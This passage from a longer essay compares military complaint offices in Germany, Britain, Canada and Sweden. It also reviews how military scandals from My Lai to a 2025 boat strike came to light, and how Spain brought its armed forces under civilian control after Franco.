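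The commissioner can demand information and files from the minister and everyone under the minister's authority. Only the minister or a permanent deputy can refuse, for compelling reasons of secrecy, and whoever refuses must defend the decision before the defense committee. The commissioner can visit any unit at any time without warning, but staff cannot make surprise visits on the commissioner's behalf. The commissioner can also attend closed court hearings and send cases to prosecutors. If the defense committee takes up a matter itself, the commissioner cannot pursue it.

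Any soldier can write to the commissioner directly, without telling a superior. The armed forces must explain this right to recruits at the start of training and post the commissioner's address in every unit. A superior who uses orders or threats to stop a petition may be committing a crime, even if the attempt fails. But soldiers must write individually, and they cannot enclose documents classified as confidential or higher.

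The commissioner often asks the military to establish the facts behind a petition. The responsible superior investigates and sends the commissioner the interview records and any disciplinary orders. No one accused in the petition may run the inquiry. Delegating the investigation saves the office a great deal of work, but it means the commissioner often starts from evidence the armed forces collected about themselves.

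### The complaints of 2025

Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces recorded 4,254 cases in 2025, including 2,819 personal petitions from service members, former members, relatives and others. Another 913 came from incident reports forwarded by the defense ministry, so the commissioner hears about some problems even when nobody complains. Petitions rose to 15.4 per thousand soldiers, the highest rate since 2016. *Pressemitteilung zum Jahresbericht 2025* (Der Wehrbeauftragte des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) attributes the number of cases partly to greater awareness of reporting and partly to the strain on the troops, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

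Personnel matters such as postings, promotions and pay made up 2,924 of the 6,960 issues the office logged. Serious misconduct was less common but increased. The commissioner counted 304 incidents linked to suspected extremism, up from 275 in 2024, and the ministry recorded 430 initial reports of sexual offenses, up from 395. Cases before the military disciplinary courts took 35 months on average, six months longer than the year before.

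Otte's main message was that Germany needs more soldiers. In his report, he calls a return to conscription "the logical next step" if too few people volunteer. Table.Media's *Annual report by the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces* (2026) described his report as the first in the series to make clear recommendations for action. Staff shortages affect soldiers' working conditions, so the commissioner can fairly raise them. But a young conscript might reasonably hesitate to complain to someone who had campaigned for conscription.

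### From a private conversation to a new policy

In October 2024, Otte's predecessor, Eva Högl, visited an airborne reconnaissance company in Lebach, in western Germany. Servicewomen there told her privately about possible sexual misconduct and what they considered a misogynistic atmosphere in a paratroop company at nearby Zweibrücken. The conversation led her to call for a study of sexual misconduct that soldiers do not report.

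Two servicewomen then reported problems through their unit's equal opportunity officer, and Högl's office took up the case in February 2025. In June, two servicewomen petitioned the commissioner and the defense minister. The paratroopers' brigade and division began large investigations, the press reported the story, and the army replaced the regiment's leadership. Otte made an unannounced visit in October and briefed the defense committee several times.

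By January 2026 the army had identified 55 accused soldiers and dismissed nine, according to ZDFheute's *Neun Bundeswehr-Soldaten aus Luftlandetruppe entlassen*. It had imposed disciplinary measures in 18 cases and referred 16 to civilian prosecutors. That month, 15 months after the conversation in Lebach, the head of the army presented a plan for all airborne troops. It calls for closer supervision, regiments that are easier to lead, better prevention, and careers that give officers and sergeants experience elsewhere in the army.

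Stern's *Nach Fallschirmjäger-Skandal jetzt 59 Beschuldigte* (2026) reported that the number of accused had risen to 59 by June. It is too early to know whether the plan has changed how paratroopers behave. The problem may also extend beyond them. ntv's *Wehrbeauftragter fordert Aufklärung bei Sanitätsregiment* (2026) reported that in October Otte demanded answers about a medical regiment where soldiers had allegedly competed to have sex with the most women in their unit.

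The commissioner's office did well here, because it learned of the problem before the public did and kept pursuing it. But the regiment's leaders had either missed the misconduct or tolerated it. Soldiers had a legal right to complain without punishment, but Thomas Röwekamp, who chairs the defense committee, said that fear of personal and professional consequences had made them much less willing to report the misconduct, according to Presse Augsburg's *Wehrbeauftragter fordert schärfere Bundeswehr-Dienstaufsicht*.

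German law forbids the parliamentary commissioner to process anonymous petitions, and the office set aside 87 of them in 2025. The commissioner can still act on information obtained in any other way, including a private talk during a visit, and can keep a petitioner's name secret on request. Pete Hegseth's 2025 order to the Pentagon's inspector general likewise ended anonymous complaints, but German soldiers give their names to someone who does not work for the defense minister.

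Complaints about money can lead to change much faster. A former serviceman told the commissioner that the armed forces had cut his transition allowance, which supports people returning to civilian life, because he had taken a private-sector job. He would have kept the full allowance in a public-sector job. The cause was a drafting mistake in a law that took effect in January 2025. The ministry ordered full payment to everyone affected, backdated to that month, and began correcting the law. The case was easy for the ministry because it agreed that the rule was a mistake and did not have to punish anyone.

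### Britain's new commissioner

Britain first appointed a service complaints commissioner after four young soldiers died at Deepcut barracks between 1995 and 2002. The commissioner could pass complaints to the armed forces and report on how the forces handled them, but could not investigate them. In 2016 a Service Complaints Ombudsman took over, who could investigate individual cases.

In most cases, the ombudsman still had to wait until a complaint had gone through the services' own process. The services aimed to settle 90 percent of complaints within 24 weeks and repeatedly missed that target. The ombudsman could intervene over delays or a refusal to accept a complaint, but could not open an inquiry into a wider problem on her own initiative. Soldiers' families could not complain about bad housing. Nicola Williams, the first ombudsman, reported year after year that the system was not efficient,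 effective and fair.

The Armed Forces Commissioner Act 2025 replaced the ombudsman with a commissioner. Like the ombudsman, the commissioner handles individual complaints, but can also investigate general welfare problems, such as housing, equipment or bullying, without waiting for a complaint. Families can contact the office. The commissioner can visit military sites in Britain unannounced, although the defense secretary can block a visit for security or safety reasons.

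The government's announcement *First ever armed forces commissioner selected to champion service personnel and families* says Britain's office is modelled on Germany's. Britain copied the visits and broad inquiries, but its parliament does not elect the commissioner. Defense Secretary John Healey chose Polly Miller-Perkins, who had served in the Royal Air Force for more than 30 years. The House of Commons Defence Committee was due to question her on March 25, 2026, but could only advise Healey. She was in post by March 30, according to *Independent champion for Armed Forces appointed as new team stands up*.

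The same announcement describes her as reporting "directly to Parliament". Under the act, however, her reports go through the defense secretary, who must present them to Parliament but can remove material for security reasons. Her long service should help her understand complaints about military life. It could also lead her to accept habits that an outsider would question, the same concern Pion-Berlin and colleagues raise about retired officers in defense ministries.

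The British office has existed for less than a year, so it is too early to judge whether it works. It is clearly needed. In September 2026, Forces News' *Pick up the phone* reported that a review of whistleblowing in defense had found confidence in the system "inconsistent" and made 13 recommendations. More complaints in the commissioner's first years could be a good sign if they came from people who had previously kept quiet. A better test will be whether she investigates something that embarrasses the defense secretary, and whether he then changes it.

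### Canada's ombudsman and the minister

Canada created its military ombudsman in 1998, after the scandal over its troops' conduct in Somalia. The office works outside the chain of command, but it operates under directives from the defense minister instead of its own law. It is funded through the defense department and reports to the minister. Gary Walbourne, ombudsman from 2014 to 2018, complained that the department controlled his staffing and spending, and asked for a law that would make the office permanent and answerable to Parliament.

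In March 2018, Canada's military ombudsman, Gary Walbourne, privately tried to show the defense minister, Harjit Sajjan, evidence of a sexual misconduct complaint against General Jonathan Vance, then head of the armed forces. By Walbourne's account, Sajjan refused to look at it. Sajjan later said that politicians should stay out of investigations, and that he had passed the matter to the officials who advise the cabinet. They got no further because Walbourne would not give them details without the complainant's consent. Vance kept his post until January 2021. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice in a case that involved another woman.

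Sajjan was reasonably concerned about political interference in investigations. But Walbourne answered to the minister alone, so he had nowhere else to take a complaint about the country's top officer. A German commissioner could have asked the defense committee for instructions to investigate, though protecting the woman's identity would have been just as hard. Walbourne's successor, Gregory Lick, also called for the office to answer to Parliament, but the office still had no law of its own when he left in 2024.

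### The four offices compared

The table uses Sweden's merged office, which took over the work of its old military ombudsman.

| | Germany | Britain | Canada | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | Parliament | Defense secretary, after an advisory hearing | Cabinet, on the defense minister's advice | Parliament |
| Who pays? | Parliament | Defense ministry | Defense department | Parliament |
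| What may it see? | Files and sites, except where secrecy is compelling | Information it needs for inquiries, and sites in Britain | Most department files, but not cabinet secrets or legal advice | Any agency's files, including secret ones |
| Who can stop it? | Minister can refuse access but must justify this to the defense committee, which can take over a case | Defense secretary can block visits | Minister can change its directives | Nobody in the government |
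| Who gets its findings? | Parliament and the public | Defense secretary, then Parliament | Minister, then the public | Agency, complainant and public, with a yearly report to parliament |
| What must follow from them? | Nothing binding | Reasons for rejecting a recommendation on an individual complaint | Nothing binding | Nothing binding, but it can prosecute officials |

By these measures Canada's office is the weakest, since one minister influences nearly all of them. Britain's commissioner has much better legal protection than Canada's ombudsman but also depends on the minister she may have to criticize. Sweden's ombudsmen have the strongest sanction, prosecution, but it only helps when somebody may have broken the law, not with complaints about moldy housing or a slow promotion.

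### Do complaints disturb command?

Commanders reasonably worry that a young officer who expects a petition to these offices after every harsh order may stop giving such orders. Investigating petitions also takes time away from training, and soldiers can use complaints to settle scores. Hegseth made similar arguments against the Pentagon's complaint system.

Judging by the German numbers, the burden appears modest. At the 2025 rate, a company of 120 soldiers would produce about two petitions a year, and most would probably concern matters such as pay or postings. Only 236 of the issues logged that year concerned leadership behavior. The commissioner cannot cancel an order, and sometimes agrees with the commander. When a sailor on the frigate *Brandenburg* complained that some of the crew could not go ashore in Beirut because their rabies vaccinations were incomplete, the commissioner supported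 the ship's command but criticized the armed forces for deploying people who were not fully vaccinated.

The office can also help people under suspicion. In April 2025 a servicewoman complained that a disciplinary investigation against her had been running since September 2023 and was blocking her next post. After the commissioner took up the case, the military's chief disciplinary lawyer criticized the delay and ordered investigators to prioritize the case. They found she had committed an offense but closed the case without disciplinary action. None of this proves that complaints never weaken discipline, since there is no comparable German force without a commissioner. But commanders also lose authority when soldiers believe nobody will deal with abuse in their unit.

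### Can ministries ignore the recommendations?

There is more evidence for the opposite objection, that ministries can ignore these offices. *Wehrbeauftragter fordert schnelle Umsetzung von Dunkelfeld-Studie* reports that in January 2026 Otte was still pressing the minister to deliver the study of unreported misconduct that Högl had recommended more than a year earlier. The minister had commissioned it, but according to Otte's annual report, only interim results were expected by mid-2026. A Berlin barracks that had needed a new mess hall since 2008 got a temporary one in September 2025.

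British ministries have ignored recommendations from stronger bodies than an ombudsman. In 2021 a parliamentary inquiry recommended taking investigations of rape and other serious sexual offenses away from the military. Successive governments declined, said Ahmed Al-Nahhas, a lawyer who represents military claimants, in LBC's *‘MoD cannot be trusted’*. An internal review of the specialist military unit that investigates such offenses has since found a "significant risk" that inspectors would rate it inadequate by civilian police standards.

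Binding recommendations would create another problem, because an ombudsman could then order spending or personnel changes without being responsible for the budget or the unit. Requiring ministers to accept each recommendation or explain their refusal by a deadline, as India's government must do for its defense committee, would put more pressure on them but leave the decision with them.

Even then, somebody in parliament has to care about the explanation. Hellmuth Heye, Germany's second commissioner, thought the Bundestag was paying too little attention to his reports. In 1964 he warned in the popular magazine *Quick* that the armed forces were in danger of becoming a state within the state. The articles caused an uproar, and he resigned that year.

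## How military scandals came to light

Hellmuth Heye got the Bundestag's attention only when he took his warnings to a popular magazine. Similarly, in many large military scandals, somebody in authority already knew about the misconduct, but little happened until a reporter or a victim's family made it public.

The table covers twelve cases and dates each exposure from the first public account that officials had to answer, which was not always the first published. Some of the allegations are still disputed, particularly those about British special forces and the 2025 boat strike.

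| Event | Public exposure | Delay | Who exposed it | Who already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai massacre, March 1968 | November 1969 | 20 months | Seymour Hersh, a freelance reporter | Army commanders; later the Army's inspector general and members of Congress |
| Secret bombing of Cambodia, from March 1969 | July 1973 | Over 4 years | Hal Knight, a retired Air Force major | A few senior members of Congress |
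| Sexual assaults at the Tailhook naval aviators' convention, September 1991 | October 1991 | 7 weeks | *San Diego Union* | A victim's admiral; Navy investigators |
| Killing of a Somali teenager by Canadian soldiers, March 1993 | Spring 1993 | About 2 weeks | A reporter visiting the base | Canadian commanders and military police |
| Abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, October–December 2003 | April 2004 | 4 to 6 months | CBS | Army criminal investigators; Pentagon leaders |
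| Killing of 24 Iraqis by US Marines at Haditha, November 2005 | March 2006 | 4 months | *Time* | Marine commanders |
| Neglect of patients at Walter Reed, from about 2004 | February 2007 | 2 years or more | *The Washington Post* | Army medical leaders; a senior House appropriator |
| "Fat Leonard" bribery, from at least 2006 | September 2013 | About 7 years | Navy investigators and federal prosecutors | Navy investigators |
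| Killings by Australian special forces, mostly 2009–13 | July 2017 | 4 to 8 years | Australian Broadcasting Corporation | The army chief; the military's inspector general |
| Alleged killings by British special forces, 2010–13 | 2014 | 1 to 4 years | Victims' families, through lawsuits | Special forces headquarters |
| Killing of Vanessa Guillén, a soldier at Fort Hood, April 2020 | Mid-2020 | Weeks | Her family | Unit leaders, about earlier harassment |
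| US strike on survivors of a boat attack, September 2025 | November 2025 | 12 weeks | *The Washington Post* | Members of Congress, in closed briefings |

Reporters exposed eight of the twelve cases, families exposed two, and an insider and an official body exposed one each. But reporters rarely found the misconduct on their own. Insiders first took the facts outside the unit in five cases: My Lai, Cambodia, Abu Ghraib, the Australian killings and the boat strike. Victims, relatives or local residents did so in another five. A reporter found the Somalia story himself. An official body both found the wrongdoing and made it public only in the Fat Leonard case.

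In five of the cases, members of Congress or an inspector general were among those who already knew. So the main failure was usually that officials had at least part of the story but disbelieved it, kept it secret or took years to investigate.

### My Lai

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in and around My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to try to stop them and reported the killings to his company commander before noon. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which condenses the Army's later inquiry, a weakened version of his account reached the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, the next day.

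Koster told Colonel Oran Henderson to investigate, although Henderson commanded the brigade responsible and had flown over the village during the operation. Henderson interviewed Thompson, then asked 30 to 40 soldiers, as a group, whether they had seen any atrocities. He reported that artillery and gunships had accidentally killed 20 civilians. In April a Vietnamese district chief wrote that US troops had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another, and Henderson dismissed the charge as enemy propaganda.

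Other people who could have raised the alarm kept quiet. Hersh (1969) reported in *I sent them a good boy and they made him a murderer* that the company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had asked a sergeant not to write to his congressman. An Army photographer, Ronald Haeberle, kept color pictures of the atrocities and sold them after he left the Army. According to the chapter of the Army inquiry posted by Famous Trials, a legal history site, he served outside the task force and had less reason to fear retaliation than its soldiers did.

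Ron Ridenhour heard about the killings at My Lai from several soldiers who had been there. On March 29, 1969, by then a civilian, he wrote to the president, 23 members of Congress and the Pentagon's leaders. The Army's inspector general gave the case to Colonel William Wilson, who described his work in American Heritage's *I Had Prayed to God That This Thing Was Fiction…*. Wilson had no power to subpoena civilians, so he traveled the country with a court reporter and interviewed former soldiers who agreed to talk. On July 16, in an Indiana motel, Paul Meadlo confessed that he and Lieutenant William Calley had shot a group of about 80 villagers. Wilson reported his findings the next day, 11 weeks after his first interview.

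The Army charged Calley with murder in September but did not announce how many people it accused him of killing. The Associated Press sent out a 190-word item. Time's *Miscue on the Massacre* reports that no newspaper or broadcaster called the AP to ask for more. In October, Hersh got a tip that the Army was trying to keep a court-martial quiet. He tracked down Calley, and about 35 newspapers printed his story on November 13.

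Within two weeks the Army appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to examine the original investigations. His inquiry found that a second company had killed about 90 civilians in another hamlet the same day. Wilson's investigation had not covered those killings. The Peers inquiry also identified 28 officers who had suppressed information or lied, according to the ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. Ridenhour's letters were enough to start an honest investigation of the killings, but the Army did not examine the cover-up until the press published the story.

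Courts convicted only Calley, who served about three years, mostly under house arrest. Congress made it harder to prosecute one sergeant. A House subcommittee under F. Edward Hébert had questioned witnesses in secret and refused to release their testimony, so a military judge barred prosecutors from calling some of them at the sergeant's trial, which ended in acquittal.

### Abu Ghraib

In late 2003, US military police at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, beat and sexually humiliated Iraqi detainees and photographed the abuse. There had been warnings. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the Army had already charged four soldiers from the same battalion with abusing prisoners at another camp. The book chapter *A Scandal Breaks* reports that human rights groups and some soldiers also complained. In February 2004 the Red Cross sent American officials a confidential report of beatings,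 sleep deprivation and exposure to extreme heat and cold.

On January 13, 2004, Joseph Darby, a military policeman, gave Army criminal investigators a disc of photographs of prisoners being abused at Abu Ghraib. The chain of command acted quickly at first. Senior Pentagon officials heard descriptions of the pictures within days, and on January 19 the US commander in Iraq ordered a secret inquiry, according to EBSCO's *CBS Broadcasts Photos of Abused and Tortured Prisoners at Abu Ghraib*. Major General Antonio Taguba finished the inquiry by March 9 and found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses".

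The military told the public only that it was investigating reports of detainee abuse. Even inside the Pentagon, Taguba had trouble getting people to read his findings. Scoop's *How Antonio Taguba became a Abu Ghraib casualty*, a reprint of Hersh's 2007 account, reports that one lieutenant general refused to look at the photographs because he did not want to know what they showed.

The family of Ivan Frederick, one of the accused soldiers, thought the Army was blaming low-ranking soldiers for a policy set higher up. His uncle wrote to 17 members of Congress with little result, then helped bring the story to CBS. CBS held its report for two weeks at the Pentagon's request and broadcast the photographs on April 28. Soon afterward, Taguba testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to DVIDS, the military's news service, he blamed a failure of leadership "from the brigade commander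 on down" and said the soldiers had received no training in the Geneva Convention during their tour at the prison.

Darby's disc was enough to start prosecutions without help from the press. But Taguba had orders to investigate only the military police (Taguba 2004, *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*). The broadcast forced a wider inquiry into who had approved harsh treatment. In December 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the claim that a few soldiers had acted on their own and connected the abuse to interrogation methods that Donald Rumsfeld had authorized for Guantánamo Bay in 2002. By then Rumsfeld had left office, and courts-martial had convicted 11 soldiers, all enlisted.

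### Fat Leonard

Leonard Francis, a businessman in Singapore known as "Fat Leonard", supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports. He overcharged the Navy by tens of millions of dollars and gave officers cash, travel and prostitutes as bribes for steering ships to ports where he could charge more.

The Naval Criminal Investigative Service opened two fraud investigations into Leonard Francis's company, Glenn Defense Marine Asia, in 2010, according to Corruption Tracker's *Glenn Defense Marine Asia and the US 7th Fleet*. Agents in Singapore filed their progress reports in an internal database. John Beliveau, a colleague who sat nearby, read them and passed them to Francis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-NCIS agent gets 12 years in prison in 'Fat Leonard' Navy fraud* (2016).

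Beliveau leaked information that Francis could use to protect himself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NCIS Supervisory Special Agent Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison*, it included the names of cooperating witnesses, the bills investigators doubted, the email accounts they had obtained and the steps they planned next. In July 2011 Beliveau also advised Francis how to answer questions about a false claim for port fees in Thailand.

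Investigators used the leak to catch both men. They put false reports in the database suggesting the case was closing, and Francis felt safe enough to fly to San Diego in September 2013. Agents arrested him there and arrested Beliveau in Virginia. By the time a judge sentenced Beliveau in October 2016, prosecutors had charged 16 people, 11 of them current or former Navy officials. They later charged a retired admiral and eight other officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Navy Admiral and Eight Other Officers Indicted*. Some of the later cases failed, and in 2023 a judge threw out four officers' felony convictions because of prosecutors' misconduct.

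Investigators deserve credit for the arrests, but their earlier record was poor. *The Washington Post* reported in 2016 that the service had opened 27 investigations of Francis's company since 2006 and closed them without action. The leaks probably explain only some of those failures, because many Navy officers had ignored complaints about Francis or vouched for him. The case also shows why an investigator's colleagues should not be able to browse sensitive files. GAO found that the Pentagon's whistleblower systems left files open to the same kind of browsing.

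### The Brereton inquiry

The Australian army learned about killings in Afghanistan partly through a review of its special forces' culture. Soldiers began telling Samantha Crompvoets, the sociologist commissioned to do the review, about possible war crimes, according to SBS News' *The expert whose work sparked the Afghan war crimes report*. The head of special operations, Major General Jeff Sengelman, had also heard serious rumors by late 2015, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry FAQ*.

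In March 2016 the army chief, Lieutenant General Angus Campbell, asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force to investigate, according to the Afghanistan Inquiry Implementation Oversight Panel (2024). The Inspector-General appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and a major general in the reserves. Brereton's team worked outside the chain of command and questioned 423 witnesses over four years. In November 2020 it reported credible information that 25 Australian personnel had taken part in unlawfully killing 39 Afghans. It found that some patrol commanders had ordered new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, and that soldiers had planted weapons on bodies.

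Afghans had complained much earlier. Brereton found that Australian officers had tended to dismiss their complaints as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation. Henderson had treated the district chief's letter much the same way, and a Marine spokesman told *Time* that its questions about Haditha repeated al-Qaeda propaganda. Some complaints in a war are propaganda, but an officer who assumes this without checking makes it easy for his soldiers to escape scrutiny.

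The public got its first detailed account in July 2017, when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published leaked defense documents. Their source, the military lawyer David McBride, later received a prison sentence of more than five years. Brereton had already begun his inquiry, but the leak made it harder for the government to suppress the inquiry's findings.

The Brereton inquiry could compel soldiers to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them. A new office therefore had to build criminal cases almost from scratch, and police brought the first murder charge only in March 2023. Soldiers' lawyers and others have criticized the inquiry's methods. IGADF (2026), a review by the inspector general's office, found many of the criticisms vague, based on hearsay or unsupported by primary evidence. The review is unlikely to persuade those critics, because the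 same office ran the inquiry.

### What official inquiries added

Official bodies seldom exposed these scandals first, but they often found that the misconduct was much worse than reported. After Tailhook, the Navy's investigators identified 26 women as victims. The Pentagon's inspector general then took over and counted 83 women and seven men. The inspector general could compel hundreds of officers to sit for interviews, which reporters could not do. Even so, no court-martial convicted anyone of the assaults.

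In Canada, a commission of inquiry into a killing by soldiers exposed largely separate misconduct at headquarters. On March 16, 1993, Canadian paratroopers in Somalia tortured and killed Shidane Arone, a 16-year-old who had entered their camp. Jim Day, a reporter from a newspaper near their home base, broke the story after learning that a soldier under arrest had tried to hang himself. The commission later heard that defense officials had altered documents before giving them to a journalist, and the head of the armed forces, General Jean Boyle, resigned in October 1996. Three months later, the government cut the inquiry short before it had fully examined how senior officials handled Arone's death.

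In 2011, British officers raised concerns about killings by special forces, but headquarters filed away typed notes of those concerns, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. Lawsuits over the deaths led to a military police investigation in 2014, which ended five years later without charges. Reid (2025) reports that lawyers for the families count more than 80 suspicious deaths.

A public inquiry led by a judge is examining the killings and the failed police investigation. The former head of operations at special forces headquarters gave evidence in a closed hearing of about two and a half days (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, *N1466 Evidence Summary*). He alleged that the director of special forces made a "conscious decision" to cover up possible war crimes (Moore, *Special forces chief made ‘conscious’ choice to cover up war crimes*). The inquiry has not yet ruled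 on his claim.

After Vanessa Guillén, a soldier, disappeared from Fort Hood, Texas, in April 2020, her family campaigned publicly for answers. Another soldier had killed her. The Army had recorded an average of 129 felonies a year at the base between 2014 and 2019, but Congress did not effectively intervene until Guillén died, according to Leah Foodman, an Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute. Within months, a committee of civilians appointed by the Army secretary reported that the base's leaders had allowed sexual harassment and assault to continue. The Army removed or suspended 14 leaders, and the case helped persuade Congress to change who prosecutes sexual assault.

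Foodman argues that small bodies devoted to one subject can oversee such problems better than busy congressional committees. Her other example, West Point's Board of Visitors, only partly supports this. In the late 1970s the board reported that the academy's admission of women was going well, while women cadets were suffering harassment and assault. Regular visits alone had not revealed the abuse, because the women had good reason not to complain. Foodman found that the board became more alert as its membership grew more diverse.

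### The boat strike

On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs. The first strike killed nine of the 11 people aboard. The two survivors spent about an hour trying to turn over the wreckage before further strikes killed them, according to people who described the classified video to Reuters (TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed*).

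*The Intercept* reported the killing of survivors that same month, but Congress did not begin a serious inquiry until *The Washington Post* published its own account on November 28. The *Post* reported that Pete Hegseth had given an order to "kill everybody". It also reported that lawmakers had heard in closed briefings that the second attack was meant to sink the wreckage, so they knew about the strike but had received a much more innocent explanation.

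Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, briefed senior legislators on December 4. He had believed that cocaine was keeping the wreckage afloat and that somebody might recover it. According to Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack that killed boat strike*, Hegseth said he had not stayed to watch the second strike but that Bradley had made the right decision. Legal experts told PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) that deliberately attacking survivors would be a crime.

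Lawrence (2025), in *Group of lawmakers will be shown full video of controversial U.S. boat*, reports that both armed services committees were due to see the full video of the boat strike on December 17, but that Hegseth refused to release it to the public. Among the few legislators who had already watched it, most Republicans thought the strike was legitimate and most Democrats thought it might be a war crime. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, said that month that he was satisfied and ready to end its inquiry.

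In August 2026, the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties counted no civilian deaths from the boat strikes, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The next month, the Project On Government Oversight's *One Year and 227 Deaths Later, the Public Still Doesn’t Have Answers* (2026) put the campaign's death toll at 227. The committees obtained the video, which is the best evidence of what happened on September 2, but the public doesn't have it and must choose between the parties' descriptions.

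### The cases nobody hears about

A list of scandals is a biased sample, because wrongdoing that routine checks catch early seldom becomes a scandal. Suppose 100 officers take bribes, investigators quietly catch 90 of them within months, and reporters later expose eight of the others. A list of bribery scandals would include the eight cases that reporters exposed but none of the 90 that investigators caught. Concealment also helps turn misconduct into a scandal, so it is not surprising that officials already knew something in all twelve cases.

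Official bodies detect far more wrongdoing than the table suggests. The Army recorded roughly 770 felonies at Fort Hood alone in the six years before Guillén's death, and few of them attracted national attention. The money that the Pentagon inspector general's criminal investigators recover is further evidence of this. For fraud and ordinary crime, the press probably uncovers only a small fraction of what investigators do.

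In 2024, reporters for *In the Dark*, a podcast from *The New Yorker*, published a database of 781 possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan that the US military had investigated. Very few had become public scandals. Military investigators dismissed nearly two-thirds of the allegations because they did not believe a crime had occurred. In 151 cases, they found evidence of a crime or an unjustified use of force. The reporters identified 572 alleged perpetrators in those cases, of whom 130 were convicted.

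Operation Northmoor, the British military police investigation of special forces, examined 675 allegations, cost £10 million and led to no prosecutions, according to Ceasefire's *What the Afghan data breach and superinjunction reveal about the MoD’s culture*. Many allegations may have been false, and evidence is hard to collect in a war zone. But *Report of Alan Pughsley*, a former police chief's review for the public inquiry, severely criticized the investigation. The investigation was poorly led and lacked resources, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*. The lack of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence that the soldiers did nothing wrong.

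Military investigators thus learn about many possible war crimes without help from reporters, but they have often failed to investigate them thoroughly enough to establish what happened. Outside pressure seems to matter most at that stage. It led the Army to examine the My Lai cover-up and Britain to review its military police. These figures leave out killings that nobody reported.

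## Building civilian oversight in new democracies

In a country that has just left authoritarian rule, officers may still dispute civilians' right to hold an inquiry. Officials in the American scandals often slowed or misled inquiries, but they rarely disputed that right. Officers in new democracies often run the defense ministry, spend money that parliament never votes on, and try soldiers in their own courts. Some also hold seats in the legislature or jobs in the civil service.

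*Civil-Military Relations* (Bruneau and Croissant, 2019) describes five areas of decision that civilians have to control: who may hold political office, general public policy, internal security, national defense, and the military's own organization. Civilians can gain control of some of these long before others. In Chile, they took over the government in 1990, but for the next 15 years the president could not freely dismiss the head of the army.

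### Spain's sequence

Narcís Serra was Spain's defense minister from 1982 to 1991 and later advised other governments on military reform. In *Controlling the Armed Forces in Democratic Transitions* (2002), he describes two stages of reform. First the armed forces stop intervening in politics, and then civilians start directing defense policy. The process he was describing began with a weak bargain and nearly failed, but he had largely run it himself, so he had reason to present it as orderly.

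General Francisco Franco personally commanded Spain's armed forces, and the army, navy and air force each had its own ministry. When he died in November 1975, his successors had no legal means of controlling the armed forces. According to *Spanish Case Study* (Bruneau 2000), they won the officers' acquiescence by promising to protect the monarchy and the unity of Spain, and to buy modern equipment. In January 1977 the cabinet agreed to raise the defense budget by 31 percent a year.

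That July the government merged the three ministries into one. At first a general ran the new ministry, which had few staff and little power. Serra (1986), in *La política española de defensa*, recalled that it did not have its own headquarters building until 1985. A 1980 law made the prime minister responsible for directing a war but gave him no clear authority over the forces that would fight it. The service chiefs jointly headed the chain of command.

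On February 23, 1981, armed Civil Guards seized parliament with the cabinet inside, and some army units mobilized to support them. The coup failed after King Juan Carlos publicly opposed it. Other officers planned a coup for October 27, 1982, the day before the election that brought Serra's Socialist party to power, according to Navajas Zubeldia (2011), in *El fin del «problema militar»*. The main reforms came after these plots:

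| Year | Step | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | A law puts the prime minister and defense minister above the service chiefs | Civilians can decide plans and budgets |
| 1984 | The government appoints a new top command and raises military pay | It can work with chiefs it has chosen, and officers have less reason to resist cuts |
| 1984–86 | The government starts cutting the officer corps from 66,505 to 58,223 | More of the budget can go to equipment |
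| 1985 | New codes limit military courts to military offenses | Commanders lose power over civilians and verdicts |
| 1989 | One law reorganizes military careers and education | Officers' training moves closer to civilian education |

Ending the threat of a coup had to come first, because officers who could overthrow the government could reverse any other reform. Spain's civilian Supreme Court helped in 1983 by raising the sentence of General Alfonso Armada, one of the coup plotters, from six years to 30. The government also kept the army out of the fight against ETA, a Basque separatist group that was murdering officers partly to provoke the military into intervening. Serra thought that using soldiers would support ETA's claim to be at war with the Spanish state. Using them would also have drawn the army back into politics.

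The ministry next needed legal authority. The 1984 law reduced the joint chiefs to an advisory body and created a chief of the defense staff who worked under the minister. In his 1986 lecture, Serra explained that the ministry could begin serious planning only after it had the power to decide matters that officers had treated as their own. Its first general defense plan followed in 1985.

The generals' ages helped Serra gain control of senior appointments. Efe's *Entre 1983 y 1984 habrá una profunda remodelación de los mandos militares* (August 1983) reported that only three of the army's 20 lieutenant generals would still be in the active command group at the end of 1984. Serra could therefore choose many new leaders without a purge. He replaced the top command again in 1986 and 1989, and he thought it helped that the chiefs changed while the minister stayed.

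Serra also raised military pay in June 1984, six months before the officer cuts began. The increases ranged from 15.5 percent for sergeants to 33.2 percent for the most senior generals and admirals. Officers who left early under a voluntary scheme kept their pay. Serra avoided the word "reform" and called the program "modernization".

Spain's reforms of military courts and schools took longest. Under a 1945 code, military courts tried crimes that had little to do with the armed forces, and the general in charge of each military region approved their verdicts. Spain began changing this in 1980 and finished in 1989. Its defense ministry was still reforming advanced military education in 1993. These reforms could wait because they mattered most for the next generation of officers, who would run the armed forces decades later.

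### Chile's copper money

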